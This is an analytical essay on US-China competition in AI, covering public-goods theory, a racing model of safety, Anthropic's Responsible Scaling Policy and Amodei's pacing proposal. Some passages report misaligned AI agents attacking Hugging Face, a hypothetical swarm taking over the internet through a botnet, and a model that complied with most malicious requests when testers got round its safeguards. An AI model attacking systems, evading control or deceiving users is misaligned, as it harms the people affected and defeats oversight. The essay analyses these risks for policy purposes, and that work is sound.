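The United States is in a stronger position on compute. Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, by the technology analyst Dan Wang, puts US capacity at roughly seven times China's. Some people in Washington have concluded that the United States could lock in its lead through chips, cloud services and frontier models. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* calls that belief a myth.

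### Leadership as writing the standards

A technical standard is an agreed specification, such as the width of a screw thread or the format in which two programs exchange data. A country gains when others adopt a standard its companies already follow, because its products fit without changes and its rivals must redesign theirs. Standards can come from formal bodies, such as the International Telecommunication Union, where Hüsch considers China to have long been successful. They can also follow from market reach, when so many people use one product that other companies make theirs compatible with it.

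People often discuss technical standards together with rules about what governments and companies may do with AI. In *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership*, Wong and Fedasiuk (2026) see China's diplomacy on such rules as a threat to the American position. *US-China rivalry turns AI governance into the new battleground for global power*, from Gulf News, reports that Xi Jinping has renewed his proposal for a global pact on AI governance without explaining how it would work.

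Standards are the hardest of these forms of leadership to measure. One could count proposals submitted, committee chairs held or standards adopted, but a country can win many votes on specifications that nobody uses. Hüsch thinks diplomacy can't make a country an AI leader without other strengths to support it, such as China's economic power. That seems right for standards too, since a company has little reason to follow a specification unless it wants to sell to the people who use it.

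### If AI automates AI research

In all of Ding's cases, people did the research, even when engineers used computers to design better computers, but this may not be true of AI. Baily and colleagues find suggestive evidence that generative AI is also an "invention of a method of invention", a technology that makes research more efficient. If AI soon automates AI research, the country with the best model could extend its lead faster than its rival could spread an older model through its factories.

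According to Segal, in *The AI Balance of Power*, many leaders of frontier labs believe superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people in every field, could arrive in three to five years if more compute and data keep producing better models. Segal thinks its arrival would transform geopolitics, but he doesn't take it for granted. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* says the United States would have the decisive advantage if compute and the race to general AI were all that mattered.

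Automation could also undermine Ding's explanation of diffusion. He thinks countries need many engineers because fitting a technology to each hospital or factory takes skilled work. If AI could do that work, a country that had trained too few engineers could pay for AI instead, and the supplier of the best models might decide which countries adopted AI fastest.

Ding replies that people in every generation tend to think they live at a uniquely important time. That is a reason for caution, but it does little to show whether this technology can do research.

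The economist Jason Furman gives a better argument in Homeland Security News Wire's *Who'll Win AI Race?*. He compares frontier models to cars that keep getting faster. Racing drivers care about the difference between 100 and 500 miles an hour, but almost nobody else does, and most AI users may likewise be content with a model well short of the best. However, Furman makes exceptions for cybersecurity and some cutting-edge research, and research is where the objection applies.

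The most convincing reply is that discoveries spread even when a machine makes them. Ding argues that no country has ever monopolised a foundational innovation. Foreign Affairs' *How AI Innovation Becomes Geopolitical Power* (2026) accepts that AI is beginning to automate research but still expects the resulting discoveries to reach America's rivals quickly. The United States would have only a short time to turn them into something lasting, so leading at the frontier is "essential but insufficient". Armies may be slow to make use of new discoveries. The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model* says that they take years to absorb AI, which makes a lead of a few months almost meaningless militarily, although Anthropic thinks they could field a new AI ability within weeks.

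The diffusion side therefore has the better argument as long as rivals can copy a discovery before its owner has made much use of it. Rivals have mostly done so until now, as China's lag in months has shown no lasting increase since 2023. But people did nearly all the research for most of that time, so the record can't show what would happen once AI did most of it.

### What a delay costs under these definitions

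If diffusion decides who leads in AI, a short delay at the frontier matters little. Suppose AI takes 20 years to spread through an economy. Holding back the newest models for three months would delay that spread by at most three months. A rule that made adoption take a tenth longer would add two years, eight times as much. The frontier delay might slow adoption by less than three months, because some organizations are held back by other problems, such as a hospital that still keeps its records on paper.

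Rules for frontier developers and rules for ordinary users therefore need separate assessments. Requiring a few companies to test their models longer has little effect on diffusion, while requiring every small business to document its use of AI could slow it considerably. Some rules may speed diffusion. Hüsch suggests that testing and strict safety requirements could make the public more confident about adopting AI, in which case a safety rule might offset part of the burden it imposes.

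Delay looks more harmful to someone who cares about market reach, because a customer who goes to a rival may not come back. In *America’s AI edge is trust. China is betting we’ll squander it*, Sotiriadis warns that delay favours the challenger in a close race. He also counts dependable access among America's main advantages, so cutting off foreign users could do more harm than releasing a model late. Publishing its safety tests could even benefit a country that wants to write the standards, since other countries might adopt them.

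According to Qian, people often argue against slowing down on the grounds that the United States is good at the frontier and China is good at something else, such as diffusion, so America would lose its only advantage. She thinks many of this argument's claims about China are wrong. The argument also has a logical problem, because if diffusion decides the contest, a lead of a few months at the frontier is not worth much, and America should worry instead about whether its hospitals and small businesses adopt AI. The argument makes more sense for a government that doesn't know which definition of leadership is right, since it would want to keep the frontier lead in case Ding is wrong about diffusion.

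## Leadership as supplying public goods

The definitions so far treat money or time spent on safety as something a leader gives up. An older tradition in economics and international relations counts such spending as part of leading. By that standard, a country with the best models or the most users leads the others only if it also pays for things all countries need.

### One country to keep the system stable

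The economist Charles Kindleberger made the classic argument in *The World in Depression* (1973), a history of the 1930s slump. The Independent Institute, an American think tank, quotes his main lesson from the period: "for the world economy to be stabilized, there has to be one stabilizer". He wanted the stabilizing country to keep its markets fairly open to goods that nobody else would buy, lend more abroad when other lenders cut back, and lend in a panic when nobody else would.

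All of this is expensive, because cheap imports hurt the country's own producers and borrowers may never repay loans made in a crisis. Kindleberger thought Britain had played this role before the First World War but could no longer manage it by 1929, and that the United States was able to take over but unwilling. According to an essay from the Japanese research institute RIETI, he paid particular attention to Europe, where no government or central bank could take charge.

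The United States already had the world's largest economy in 1929, so it was a leader by most measures, but no country led in Kindleberger's sense. The same could happen in AI if the country with the strongest models left safety research and testing to others.

Some economists dispute Kindleberger's history and blame the Depression on imbalances specific to that period. Others think a country that promises rescues encourages lenders to take bigger risks. AI developers might likewise take less care if they expected a government to contain any disaster they caused.

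### Why the largest ally pays the most

A large country may carry most of a shared burden purely out of self-interest, so Kindleberger's stabiliser need not be generous. Olson and Zeckhauser (1966) explain why in *An Economic Theory of Alliances*, using two imaginary allies, Big Atlantis and Little Atlantis, that face a common enemy. Any defence one ally buys protects both.

The numbers below are invented to illustrate the argument. Each unit of defence costs 11, and Big Atlantis values every unit twice as much as Little Atlantis does.

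| Unit of defence | Worth to Big Atlantis | Worth to Little Atlantis | Worth to both |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 24 | 12 | 36 |
| Second | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| Third | 16 | 8 | 24 |
| Fourth | 12 | 6 | 18 |
| Fifth | 8 | 4 | 12 |
| Sixth | 4 | 2 | 6 |

Alone, Big Atlantis would buy four units of defence and Little Atlantis would buy one. As allies they still have only four, and Big Atlantis pays for all of them. Little Atlantis has no reason to buy a fifth, which would cost 11 and be worth only 4 to it. Big Atlantis pays 44 for defence it values at 72, a net gain of 28. Little Atlantis gains 36 without paying anything.

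The alliance also buys too little. A fifth unit is worth 12 to the two countries together and costs 11, but neither will buy it alone. If they split the cost two to one, Big Atlantis pays 7.33 for something worth 8, Little Atlantis pays 3.67 for something worth 4, and both gain slightly. Little Atlantis would still refuse to help pay for the first four units, because it gets those for free.

Real allies divide the burden more evenly than this. A small country that gets free protection has more money left over, and it will usually spend some of that on defence. Olson and Zeckhauser therefore predicted that NATO's larger members would spend a larger share of their income on defence, but not that the smaller ones would spend nothing.

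Figures for 1964 supported them. The United States spent 9 percent of its national product on defence and Luxembourg spent 1.7 percent. Across 14 members, the rankings by size of economy and by share spent had a correlation of 0.49, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. Portugal was a clear exception, with the second-smallest economy and the second-highest share. But it was fighting an independence movement in Angola, so much of that spending may have served Portugal's own purposes.

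NATO's shared pipelines and supply depots provided a second test. Members had negotiated what percentage of the cost each would pay, so no country had to bear the full cost of an addition. Here the pattern reversed, and smaller members tended to spend a larger share of their income. This fits the theory, but the facilities were in continental Europe and eventually belonged to their host countries, which gave many smaller members another reason to pay.

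Olson and Zeckhauser concluded that lecturing small allies about fairness wouldn't work, because paying little was in their interest. They recommended agreements that split the cost of each addition among the allies, as the pipeline agreement did.

Their theory fits AI best within an alliance. If the United States and its allies all benefit from safety research, the theory predicts that the United States will pay the most and that the group will still do too little. The theory fits the United States and China less well, because Big Atlantis loses nothing when its ally becomes safer, while an American government may worry that paying for safety lets China catch up.

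Blomquist and colleagues think a great power acting alone might supply some AI safety, for example by enforcing standards that mainly serve its interests. But they warn that great powers acting separately could speed up the race between them and so lose part of the benefit.

### Leaders that make others pay

Political scientists developed Kindleberger's idea into hegemonic stability theory, according to which international cooperation depends on a dominant state, or hegemon. *The limits of hegemonic stability theory* (Snidal, 1985) distinguishes a benevolent version of the theory, in which the hegemon pays for the public good and lets others enjoy it, from a coercive version, in which the hegemon is strong enough to make others contribute.

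A coercive leader may therefore choose which public good to provide and make other countries pay much of the cost. Limits on exports of chip-making equipment could work this way. If Washington pressed its allies to adopt them, foreign companies would lose sales because of a policy that Washington had chosen. A leading country's spending would then be a poor measure of its share of the cost.

Snidal also points out that the theory assumes countries can't act together, and he thinks this assumption is likely to fail. If they can, a hegemon's decline can leave everyone better off and spread the costs more fairly.

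The Atlantis example shows one way this could happen. Suppose Big Atlantis shrinks and Little Atlantis grows until they are equal, while the combined value of each unit stays the same. Each country now values the third unit at 12 and the fourth at 9. Acting separately, they would buy three units in total, one fewer than before. But if they can agree to share the cost, they will want five. They also have more reason to agree now, since neither can be sure that the other will pay alone.

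A shrinking American lead could therefore help or harm AI safety, depending on whether the countries and companies at the frontier can cooperate. Because there are few of them, an agreement is easier to negotiate, but rivalry may make it hard to keep.

Critics also question whether the goods in the theory are public. Gowa's *Rational Hegemons, Excludable Goods, and Small Groups* includes this among the challenges to the theory, which had treated free trade as a public good. A country can close its market to some trading partners while keeping it open to others. Governments can also exclude countries from the benefits of their AI work, for example by sharing safety test results only with allies. Those results are then a club good, and a leader can require payment for access to them.

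### How efforts combine

In the Atlantis example, a unit of defence is equally useful whoever buys it. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) showed that many public goods work differently. The benefit can depend on the sum of everyone's efforts, only on the largest effort (a best-shot good), or only on the smallest (a weakest-link good).

The economist Scott Barrett gives an example of each in Resources' *Why We Need to Focus on Global Public Goods*. Slowing climate change depends on countries' combined efforts, because the atmosphere responds to total emissions. Deflecting an asteroid takes one successful attempt. Eradicating smallpox required every country to stop the disease. If Somalia had failed to contain the last naturally occurring outbreak in 1977, that outbreak could have undone the campaign.

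Suppose three actors make efforts of 8, 3 and 1. The table shows what happens when somebody adds two more units of effort.

| Efforts | Sum | Best single effort | Weakest effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 3 and 1 | 12 | 8 | 1 |
| 10, 3 and 1 | 14 | 10 | 1 |
| 8, 3 and 3 | 14 | 8 | 3 |

If the leader raises its effort from 8 to 10, the sum rises to 14 and the best effort to 10, but the weakest effort stays at 1. If the weakest effort decides the outcome, the leader could cut its effort from 8 to 1 without making the outcome worse. The leader would do more good by paying to raise the third actor's effort.

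Hirshleifer found that people undersupply weakest-link goods less than ordinary public goods, and best-shot goods more. With a weakest-link good, anyone who contributes less than the others reduces everyone's benefit, including their own, so no one gains by free riding. With a best-shot good, every effort except the largest is wasted, so each actor hopes another will make the largest one. Harrison and Hirshleifer's *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods* tested these predictions in experiments where participants contributed one after another, and the results strongly confirmed them.

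Barrett is more optimistic about best-shot goods. He is confident that somebody would deflect an asteroid, because a single country would gain enough to justify paying for the whole project. His view is compatible with Hirshleifer's if the stakes are high enough. However, a review of Barrett's book *Why Cooperate?* points out that several countries might be able to pay, and each country's leaders would prefer another country to pay.

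In a chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006), Barrett argues that differences between countries can make public goods easier to supply. A country with much more at stake than the others has less reason to wait for them to act.

### Which kind of good AI safety is

Blomquist and colleagues find all three kinds of good in AI safety. They compare advances in formal verification (mathematically proving that a system meets its specification) to a best-shot good, because one group can make the discovery and everyone can use it. Basic safeguards and monitoring are closer to a weakest-link good, since unsafe development in one country could endanger all the others. Developing common standards for safety tests depends on the combined effort of many countries. Broad participation also makes it harder for developers to escape the standards by moving.

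On this view, a leading company or country should fund discoveries itself and help others adopt safeguards. But the comparison is inaccurate in several ways.

A safety discovery protects people only once developers use it. If one lab finds a reliable way to stop models from deceiving users and a rival ignores it, the rival's models stay as dangerous as they were. Even if making the discovery depends only on the lab with the best effort, protection still depends partly on the developers that do the least. A leader that pays only for research therefore neglects the work of getting other developers to use it.

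It is also hard to know in advance whose effort will succeed. If two labs work on the same problem and each has an independent 50 percent chance of solving it, the chance that at least one succeeds is 75 percent, so the second lab is worth funding even if it is no better than the first. Many other advances build on a series of smaller findings, and each lab's findings add to the others'. So even if a leader can pay for more research than anyone else, the others' research isn't redundant.

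A more serious problem with the weakest-link comparison is that it ignores how dangerous each actor's systems are. Suppose the three actors in the example need efforts of 12, 3 and 1 to make their systems safe. The third actor makes the least effort, but it does enough. The leader makes by far the greatest effort and still falls 4 short. Raising the leader's effort from 8 to 10 would reduce the danger, while extra effort by the others would achieve nothing.

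This could realistically happen with AI, because the most capable systems may also be the hardest to control. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in 2026 belonged to OpenAI, a frontier company. The leader should therefore make its own systems safe before worrying about the weakest safeguards elsewhere.

The weakest safeguards become more important as capability spreads. Because open-weight models are only months behind the frontier, an ability that a few companies have today may soon be available to thousands of developers. A leading country can regulate those companies in the meantime, but it will struggle to make everyone who downloads a model use safeguards.

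A leader can also use the time to help make potential targets harder to attack. Firefox's developers, for example, repaired flaws in the browser after Anthropic gave partners early access to Claude Mythos Preview. Such repairs protect users who install them, even against an attacker whose model has no safeguards. So a leader can sometimes reduce the harm that the weakest developer could cause, even if that developer doesn't change its behavior.

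### Sharing safety work without spreading capability

Blomquist and colleagues published their paper on AI safety as a global public good in March 2025. The sixteen authors include researchers from China, Britain and the United States. They argue that treating AI safety as a global public good gives governments a reason to fund work that markets neglect, and can help them see where cooperation serves their own interests. They propose questions for further research but don't recommend particular policies.

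They also warn that calling safety everyone's responsibility could weaken the pressure on the few companies and states that build advanced AI. One remedy is to start with national and regional rules, which make it clearer who has to act. Nuclear safety developed roughly this way. The Three Mile Island accident led to stricter safety measures in the United States, which later contributed to international standards. Aviation and food safety followed a similar path. This approach may be too slow for AI if a dangerous system can cause harm across borders before other countries adopt the rules.

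The harder problem is the overlap between safety and capability research, which Blomquist and colleagues call the "safety-capability paradox". Interpretability research, for example, studies what happens inside a model. It could help people supervise the model but also help developers build a stronger and riskier one. A government may refuse to share such research with a rival even if the rival would use some of it to make its own models safer.

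The problem is smaller for work that is easy to separate from capability. Publishing a testing protocol or an incident-response procedure should weaken a leader's position only slightly, while publishing an advance in interpretability might weaken it a great deal. Self-interest should therefore make a leader more willing to share protocols, although its rivals may need other work more.

For more sensitive research, Blomquist and colleagues suggest using intermediaries that both sides trust, or publishing a method's main principles without its technical details. Selective publication is difficult because withholding important details could make the method useless to others, while a skilled rival may be able to reconstruct less important ones. An intermediary could judge case by case, but the United States and China would first have to agree on one.

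Countries outside the rivalry could help. Blomquist and colleagues call them potential "safety entrepreneurs", since they could share their research without worrying as much about strengthening an opponent. But they would need advanced AI of their own for some of that research, and the states with the most advanced AI are currently rivals.

### Who decides what the leader pays for

Safety rules may hurt poorer countries before they help them. If testing requirements delay a useful medical or farming tool, people in a country that builds no frontier models still have to wait for it. Blomquist and colleagues compare this to climate negotiations, where developing countries feared that limits on emissions would hold back their industries. Negotiators responded by including the principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities" in the UN's climate convention, under which all countries share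 the problem but don't all have the same duties.

Blomquist and colleagues think developing countries can't rely on the promise that safe AI could eventually make every country so much richer that the early costs won't matter. Countries with no part in making the rules could miss the early benefits and lose their chance to influence later decisions. The paper therefore recommends training and shared technical knowledge as well as a place in negotiations.

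A leader may also neglect dangers that mainly affect other countries. Barrett points out in his chapter for the Task Force that effective vaccines exist for many diseases found worldwide, but not for those that threaten only the poorest countries. Rich countries would gain little directly from vaccines against the latter, so they have less reason to pay for them. AI safety research could follow the same pattern. A leading country may spend heavily on preventing cyberattacks against its own banks and much less on making models reliable in languages that few of its citizens speak.

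Payment and control can become linked, as they have in UN peacekeeping. The permanent members of the Security Council pay most of the cost and have the most say over which operations go ahead. Barrett observes that the more widely countries share the cost, the more pressure there is to change who makes the decisions. A leading country that wants others to help pay for AI safety should expect them to ask for a say in which risks to address first.

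## The case for protecting the lead before paying for anything else

Many American politicians think the leading country's first duty is to stay ahead, and that it should do nothing for safety that puts its lead at risk. Trump, the bluntest of them, thinks that winning would itself help to deal with the dangers of AI, according to Superville and Tang. He accepts that the country needs some regulation but hasn't specified any, and The Straits Times reports that he called the industry's fears "a hoax".

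House Speaker Mike Johnson takes the dangers more seriously. In a CNN interview, he told AI companies that they have a responsibility to make their products safe (The Business Times, *‘Whoever wins AI wins’*). But he opposed an emergency moratorium because "China will overlap us" (TheWrap, *Mike Johnson Punts on Jake Tapper's AI Regulation Question*). He repeated the point two days later, saying of the companies, "They don't need the government to tell them to slow it down" (Reuters, *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge*, 2026). He also rejected a transnational AI regulator, though he expected Trump and Xi to make commitments to each other.

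Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who manages relations with China on AI, said on 8 September that "there is no day after tomorrow if China wins at this," as quoted in Bloomberg's *US’ Bessent warns ‘nothing would matter’ if China wins the AI race*. In mid-September he told a congressional committee that the administration wanted "the optimal growth rate" for AI, with safeguards. Yeni Şafak's *US balances AI innovation and safety in tech race with China* reports that he also wanted to withhold advanced chips from other countries and to stop the large labs from shaping regulation for their own benefit. Around the same time, Curi and Caputo (2026) reported in *Scoop* that he was open to discussing shared risks with China.

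Johnson and Bessent therefore accept some safety work, as long as it doesn't endanger the lead. Their position makes sense only if losing to China would be worse than the disasters that more caution would prevent, and if that caution would shrink the lead enough to matter.

### Why a close race might weaken safety work

Anthropic defends the American lead partly on safety grounds. If Chinese labs are level with American ones or just behind, Anthropic expects companies in both countries to release models sooner and test them less. Governments may also put off safety rules for fear of falling behind. A large lead would relieve that pressure, and the company thinks it would also give the United States more influence in safety talks with China.

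The company supports this with evidence about Chinese labs. As of 2025, only 3 of the 13 top labs had published any safety test results, and none had published results on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks. The US government's AI testing centre found that DeepSeek's R1-0528 model complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for getting round safeguards, compared with 8 percent for the American models tested.

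These figures are a good reason not to want Chinese labs in the lead, but they don't show that a close race makes labs less careful. Showing that would require comparing the same labs when the gap was wide and when it was narrow, which Anthropic doesn't do. American labs have had close domestic rivals since 2024 and, on Anthropic's own evidence, are still more careful than Chinese ones, so competition is not the only influence on how much safety work a lab does.

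The lead also serves a different purpose in Anthropic's argument than in Trump's. If a lead is valuable because it leaves time for safety work, the leader has to use some of that time for that work to gain any extra safety.

### A pause that depends on a significant lead

In February 2026 Anthropic applied similar reasoning to its own Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of promises about catastrophic risk. In the previous version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the company promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Williams and Freund describe this in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* as a commitment to pause if the safeguards weren't ready in time.

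Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) dropped that unconditional promise. Anthropic attributes the change to a collective action problem. If one developer pauses while others continue with weak protections, the least careful developers set the pace, and the one that paused can no longer do useful safety research at the frontier. Anthropic wrote that this hadn't happened yet but was likely enough to prepare for.

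An appendix sets out what Anthropic will do in three situations. The last row of the table describes a fourth situation that the appendix leaves out.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises | Will it delay? |
|---|---|---|
| It has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor soon will | To require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, while it believes it has a significant lead |
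| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong safety argument | To match or exceed their overall reduction of risk | Yes, until it does |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |
| A competitor is close behind and has weak safeguards | Nothing specific | No promise |

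A highly capable model is roughly one that could do or greatly speed up the work of a top research team. In the February version, Anthropic's test was whether the model could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one year.

Anthropic's promise to pause while in the lead will rarely apply. Any competitor counts, including an American one, and models have typically held first place for only about seven weeks. Labs also keep their best models private, so "clear evidence" that no rival is close would be hard to get. Anthropic doesn't say how many months make a lead significant.

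The last row describes the close race that Anthropic considers so dangerous. The company has a reason for promising nothing there, since stopping alone might achieve little. But it does promise some safeguards regardless of what others do. If it goes ahead partly because other developers pose similar risks anyway, it must explain this reasoning in a published risk report. If that argument plays a major role in the decision, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must approve the report.

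Anthropic has since softened the change. In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate. The July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* adds that it "would strongly consider pausing" in cases that the appendix doesn't cover, but neither statement commits it to anything. But the old promise was also weaker than it looked. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by someone who takes significant responsibility for the change, points out that Anthropic had always reserved the right to drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones.

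### A model of the race

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models mathematically how a lead lets a team take precautions and still win. In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

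A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. Enmity ranges from 0, where the team doesn't care who succeeds, to 1, where it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Bessent's remark about there being no day after tomorrow suggests an enmity close to 1.

Armstrong and his co-authors then look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no team can improve on by changing its own choice alone. Suppose every team knows how capable the others are, and the leader is ahead of the second team by *Δ*. To overtake a leader whose safety is *s*, the second team has to cut its own safety to just under *s* − *Δ*. Its AI would then succeed with about that probability, so overtaking is worth about *s* − *Δ* to it. Letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The second team will hold back if

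*s* − *Δ* ≤ *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* ≤ *Δ*/*e*.

The leader therefore chooses a safety level of *Δ*/*e*, or complete safety if *Δ* is larger than *e*. With an enmity of 1, a lead of 0.2 gives a safety level of 0.2 and an 80 percent chance of disaster. A lead of 0.4 reduces that to 60 percent. This supports Anthropic's argument, because a leader that is further ahead takes more precautions.

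The same formula creates two difficulties for people who want to protect the lead above all. First, halving enmity makes the leader as safe as doubling its lead does, so a policy that doubles both leaves the leader no safer. Limits on chip exports, for example, could widen the American lead but also make China more hostile. Second, the leader becomes safer only by giving up some of its lead. When enmity is 1, it uses its entire lead to take precautions, and if it kept the lead instead, its AI would be as dangerous as before.

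The table uses the paper's formulas to show how the chance of disaster changes. The first row has two teams, an enmity of 1 and a *µ* of 1, and each later row changes one of these.

| Case | No team knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows every team's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1, *µ* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
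| *µ* = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

More teams usually mean more danger, partly because the top two are likely to be closer together. The exception is when each team knows only its own capability and *µ* is large, because then only weak teams take big risks, and a weak team is unlikely to beat many others.

A larger *µ* means a wider spread in capability, which reduces the danger because teams then gain less by skimping on safety. Armstrong and his co-authors think people can do little about the spread, since it depends mostly on the technology, but can reduce enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries or merging projects.

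More surprisingly, the race is safest when teams don't know how capable they or their rivals are. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take risks, and so does a leader that knows its rival is close. This is a problem for AI companies, because they can learn roughly where they stand from public tests. Anthropic's promise to pause while it has a significant lead even requires it to find out how close its competitors are.

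The percentages are not forecasts. The model has a single race with one winner, and only the winner's AI can do harm. Anthropic doesn't think the real contest has a finish line, and a company that comes second can still cause a disaster. The model also assumes that each unit of safety reduces speed by one unit, whereas some real precautions slow development very little.

### What safety rules would cost

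Scott Alexander estimated that cost in *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, a 2025 post on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He looked at California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a proposed federal law. All three focus on making the largest AI companies publish their safety policies, protect whistleblowers, test whether their models could help cause mass casualties, and report dangerous results to the government.

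His estimate has five steps.

1. The United States has about 10 times as much compute as China, which he thinks is worth a lead of one to two years.
2. Two nonprofits that test models, METR and Apollo Research, spend roughly $5 million and $15 million a year. Similar testing inside a large company might cost $25 million.
3. Training GPT-6 might cost $25 billion to $75 billion, so testing would add at most about a thousandth.
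4. People at AI labs told him that staff, complexity and delay would cost more than the tests themselves. They suggested a total of about 1 percent.
5. Likely future demands, such as outside audits and chips that report their location, might add another 1 percent.

If training costs 2 percent more, the same budget trains a model about 2 percent smaller. An American company that could have trained a model 10 times the size of China's best can now train one about 9.8 times the size. By Alexander's conversion from compute to time, this shortens the American lead by three to six days.

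Several of these numbers are guesses. If a training run cost only $2.5 billion, the testing alone would add 1 percent, and the allowance for staff and delay would bring the total to 10 percent. Even then, the United States would lose only two to four weeks of its lead. Alexander also considers ten such rules, each adding 10 percent. Together they would double the cost of training and shorten the lead by four to seven months, which would matter.

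He compares this with the effect of chips that reach China. Using projections by the Institute for Progress, he reports that the United States would add 31 times as much compute as China in 2026 if nobody smuggled chips. The ratio would fall to 10 if smuggling continued at its usual rate, and to about 2 if the United States also allowed the chip sales that Nvidia was lobbying for. The table converts each change into time at Alexander's rate of one to two years for a tenfold advantage.

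| Change | Compute ratio before | Compute ratio after | Lead lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety rules that add 2 percent to training costs | 10 | 9.8 | 3 to 6 days |
| Safety rules that add 10 percent | 10 | 9.1 | 2 to 4 weeks |
| Chip smuggling at its usual rate | 31 | 10 | 6 to 12 months |
| Large-scale chip sales to China | 10 | 2 | 8 to 17 months |

The chip figures are less exact than they look because they compare the compute each country would add in one year, while the figures for safety rules start from each country's total compute. The conversion to time also overstates the time, since China's measured lag is shorter than one to two years. But smuggling reduces the lead more than 50 times as much as the 2 percent rules do, so the conclusion doesn't depend on precise numbers.

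Nvidia's defenders argue that selling chips to China discourages it from making its own. Alexander replies that the Chinese government wants independence so badly that it would buy American chips and still develop its own. He also complains that some opponents of safety rules, including David Sacks, have tried to weaken the export controls. Anyone who opposes safety rules because they would shorten the lead by six days should worry far more about weaker export controls, which could shorten it by a year.

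Bessent is more consistent than Sacks on chips, since he wants to keep them from rivals. But he also told Congress he wanted more open AI models, while accusing Chinese developers of stealing from American developers through distillation. An American open-weight model would give the Chinese developers much of what he doesn't want them to take.

Some safety rules might even lengthen the lead. SB 53 makes companies report how they protect unreleased models from theft, which should make it harder for Chinese spies to steal them. Chips that report their location would make smuggling harder. Alexander adds that a modest rule now could prevent a small disaster that would frighten Congress into passing a much harsher rule.

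He worries more about rules that slow adoption, such as Colorado's AI Act of 2024. The act would require schools, hospitals and businesses that use AI in decisions to assess the AI for discrimination every year and let people appeal. If organisations give up on AI as a result, extra compute can't easily make up for that.

A politician who wants to protect the lead therefore has little reason to oppose disclosure and testing. According to The Business Times, Kevin Hassett, the director of Trump's National Economic Council, called Amodei's steps "pretty sensible" and thought that giving independent observers access to models could set an example for other companies.

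### Months of delay cost far more

Alexander's estimate covers paperwork, tests and the short delays they cause, but not a decision to stop training for several months or to train more slowly because the safety work isn't ready. He says little about unilateral pauses because most people who want a pause want China to join it.

If American labs stopped for three months while Chinese labs carried on, the American lead would shrink. At Alexander's rate, the loss would be the same as from a 33 to 78 percent rise in training costs, and 15 to 30 times the loss under the 2 percent rules. Three months is a third to a half of the current lead of six to nine months. Holding back a finished model while continuing to train the next one would reduce the lead by less. But Johnson's objection to a moratorium is much stronger than an objection to testing would be.

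Amodei accepts part of this objection. Kumari reports that he thinks the size of the American lead limits how far democracies can slow AI development by themselves, because Chinese projects could move ahead if American companies slowed down for longer than their lead. He and Johnson therefore agree that a long enough delay would lose the lead, but they disagree about whether the United States can safely give up any of it.

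### A national lead doesn't give a company time

Johnson and Sacks both say that companies worried about their own models are free to slow down. But a company that slows down can lose first place to an American rival, no matter how far behind China is.

The racing model shows why a larger national lead doesn't solve this. When every team knows the others' capabilities, how much safety the leader chooses depends on its lead over the second team. If the top two teams are American, pushing a Chinese team further back doesn't change that choice.

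Enmity may be lower between American companies than between the United States and China, which would let the leader choose more safety. Armstrong and his co-authors give every team the same enmity, but their reasoning also works if enmity varies. Suppose a domestic rival is 0.1 behind with an enmity of 0.2, and a Chinese rival is 0.6 behind with an enmity of 1. The leader can choose a safety level of up to 0.5 before the domestic rival tries to overtake it, and up to 0.6 before the Chinese rival does, so it will choose 0.5. If export controls left the Chinese rival 1 behind, the leader would still choose 0.5 because of the domestic rival.

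A government that wants American companies to be more careful therefore has to address the competition between them as well as China. Export controls can't address that competition, and neither can telling each company that it is free to slow down. Anthropic's policy commits it to a pause only when no competitor is close or when its competitors are already being careful, which suggests how little a company will promise when slowing down is voluntary.

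## The case for spending part of the lead on safety

Some people who want the United States to stay ahead think that a lead is useful mainly because it gives the leader time, and that the leader should use some of that time for safety research. The best-known proposal of this kind is Dario Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier*.

### Amodei's proposal

Amodei gives two reasons for slowing down now. AI has improved much faster since about the summer of 2026, mostly because companies use it to build the next generation of models. He fears this process, called recursive self-improvement, could outrun people's ability to understand and control AI. His other reason is the attack on Hugging Face. It did little damage, but he worries that within 6 to 12 months an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

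He proposes three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order.

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company gives a team of outsiders, such as METR, the same kind of access as its employees. The team checks whether the company keeps its safety promises, reports incidents, and helps to assess training processes as well as finished models.
2. **Democratic coordination.** Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this is legally difficult and needs government support.
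3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify that the other side complies.

Anthropic immediately committed to the evaluators. Under this plan, companies would keep training models but spend more time making them safe, and the evaluators would confirm that they had done so.

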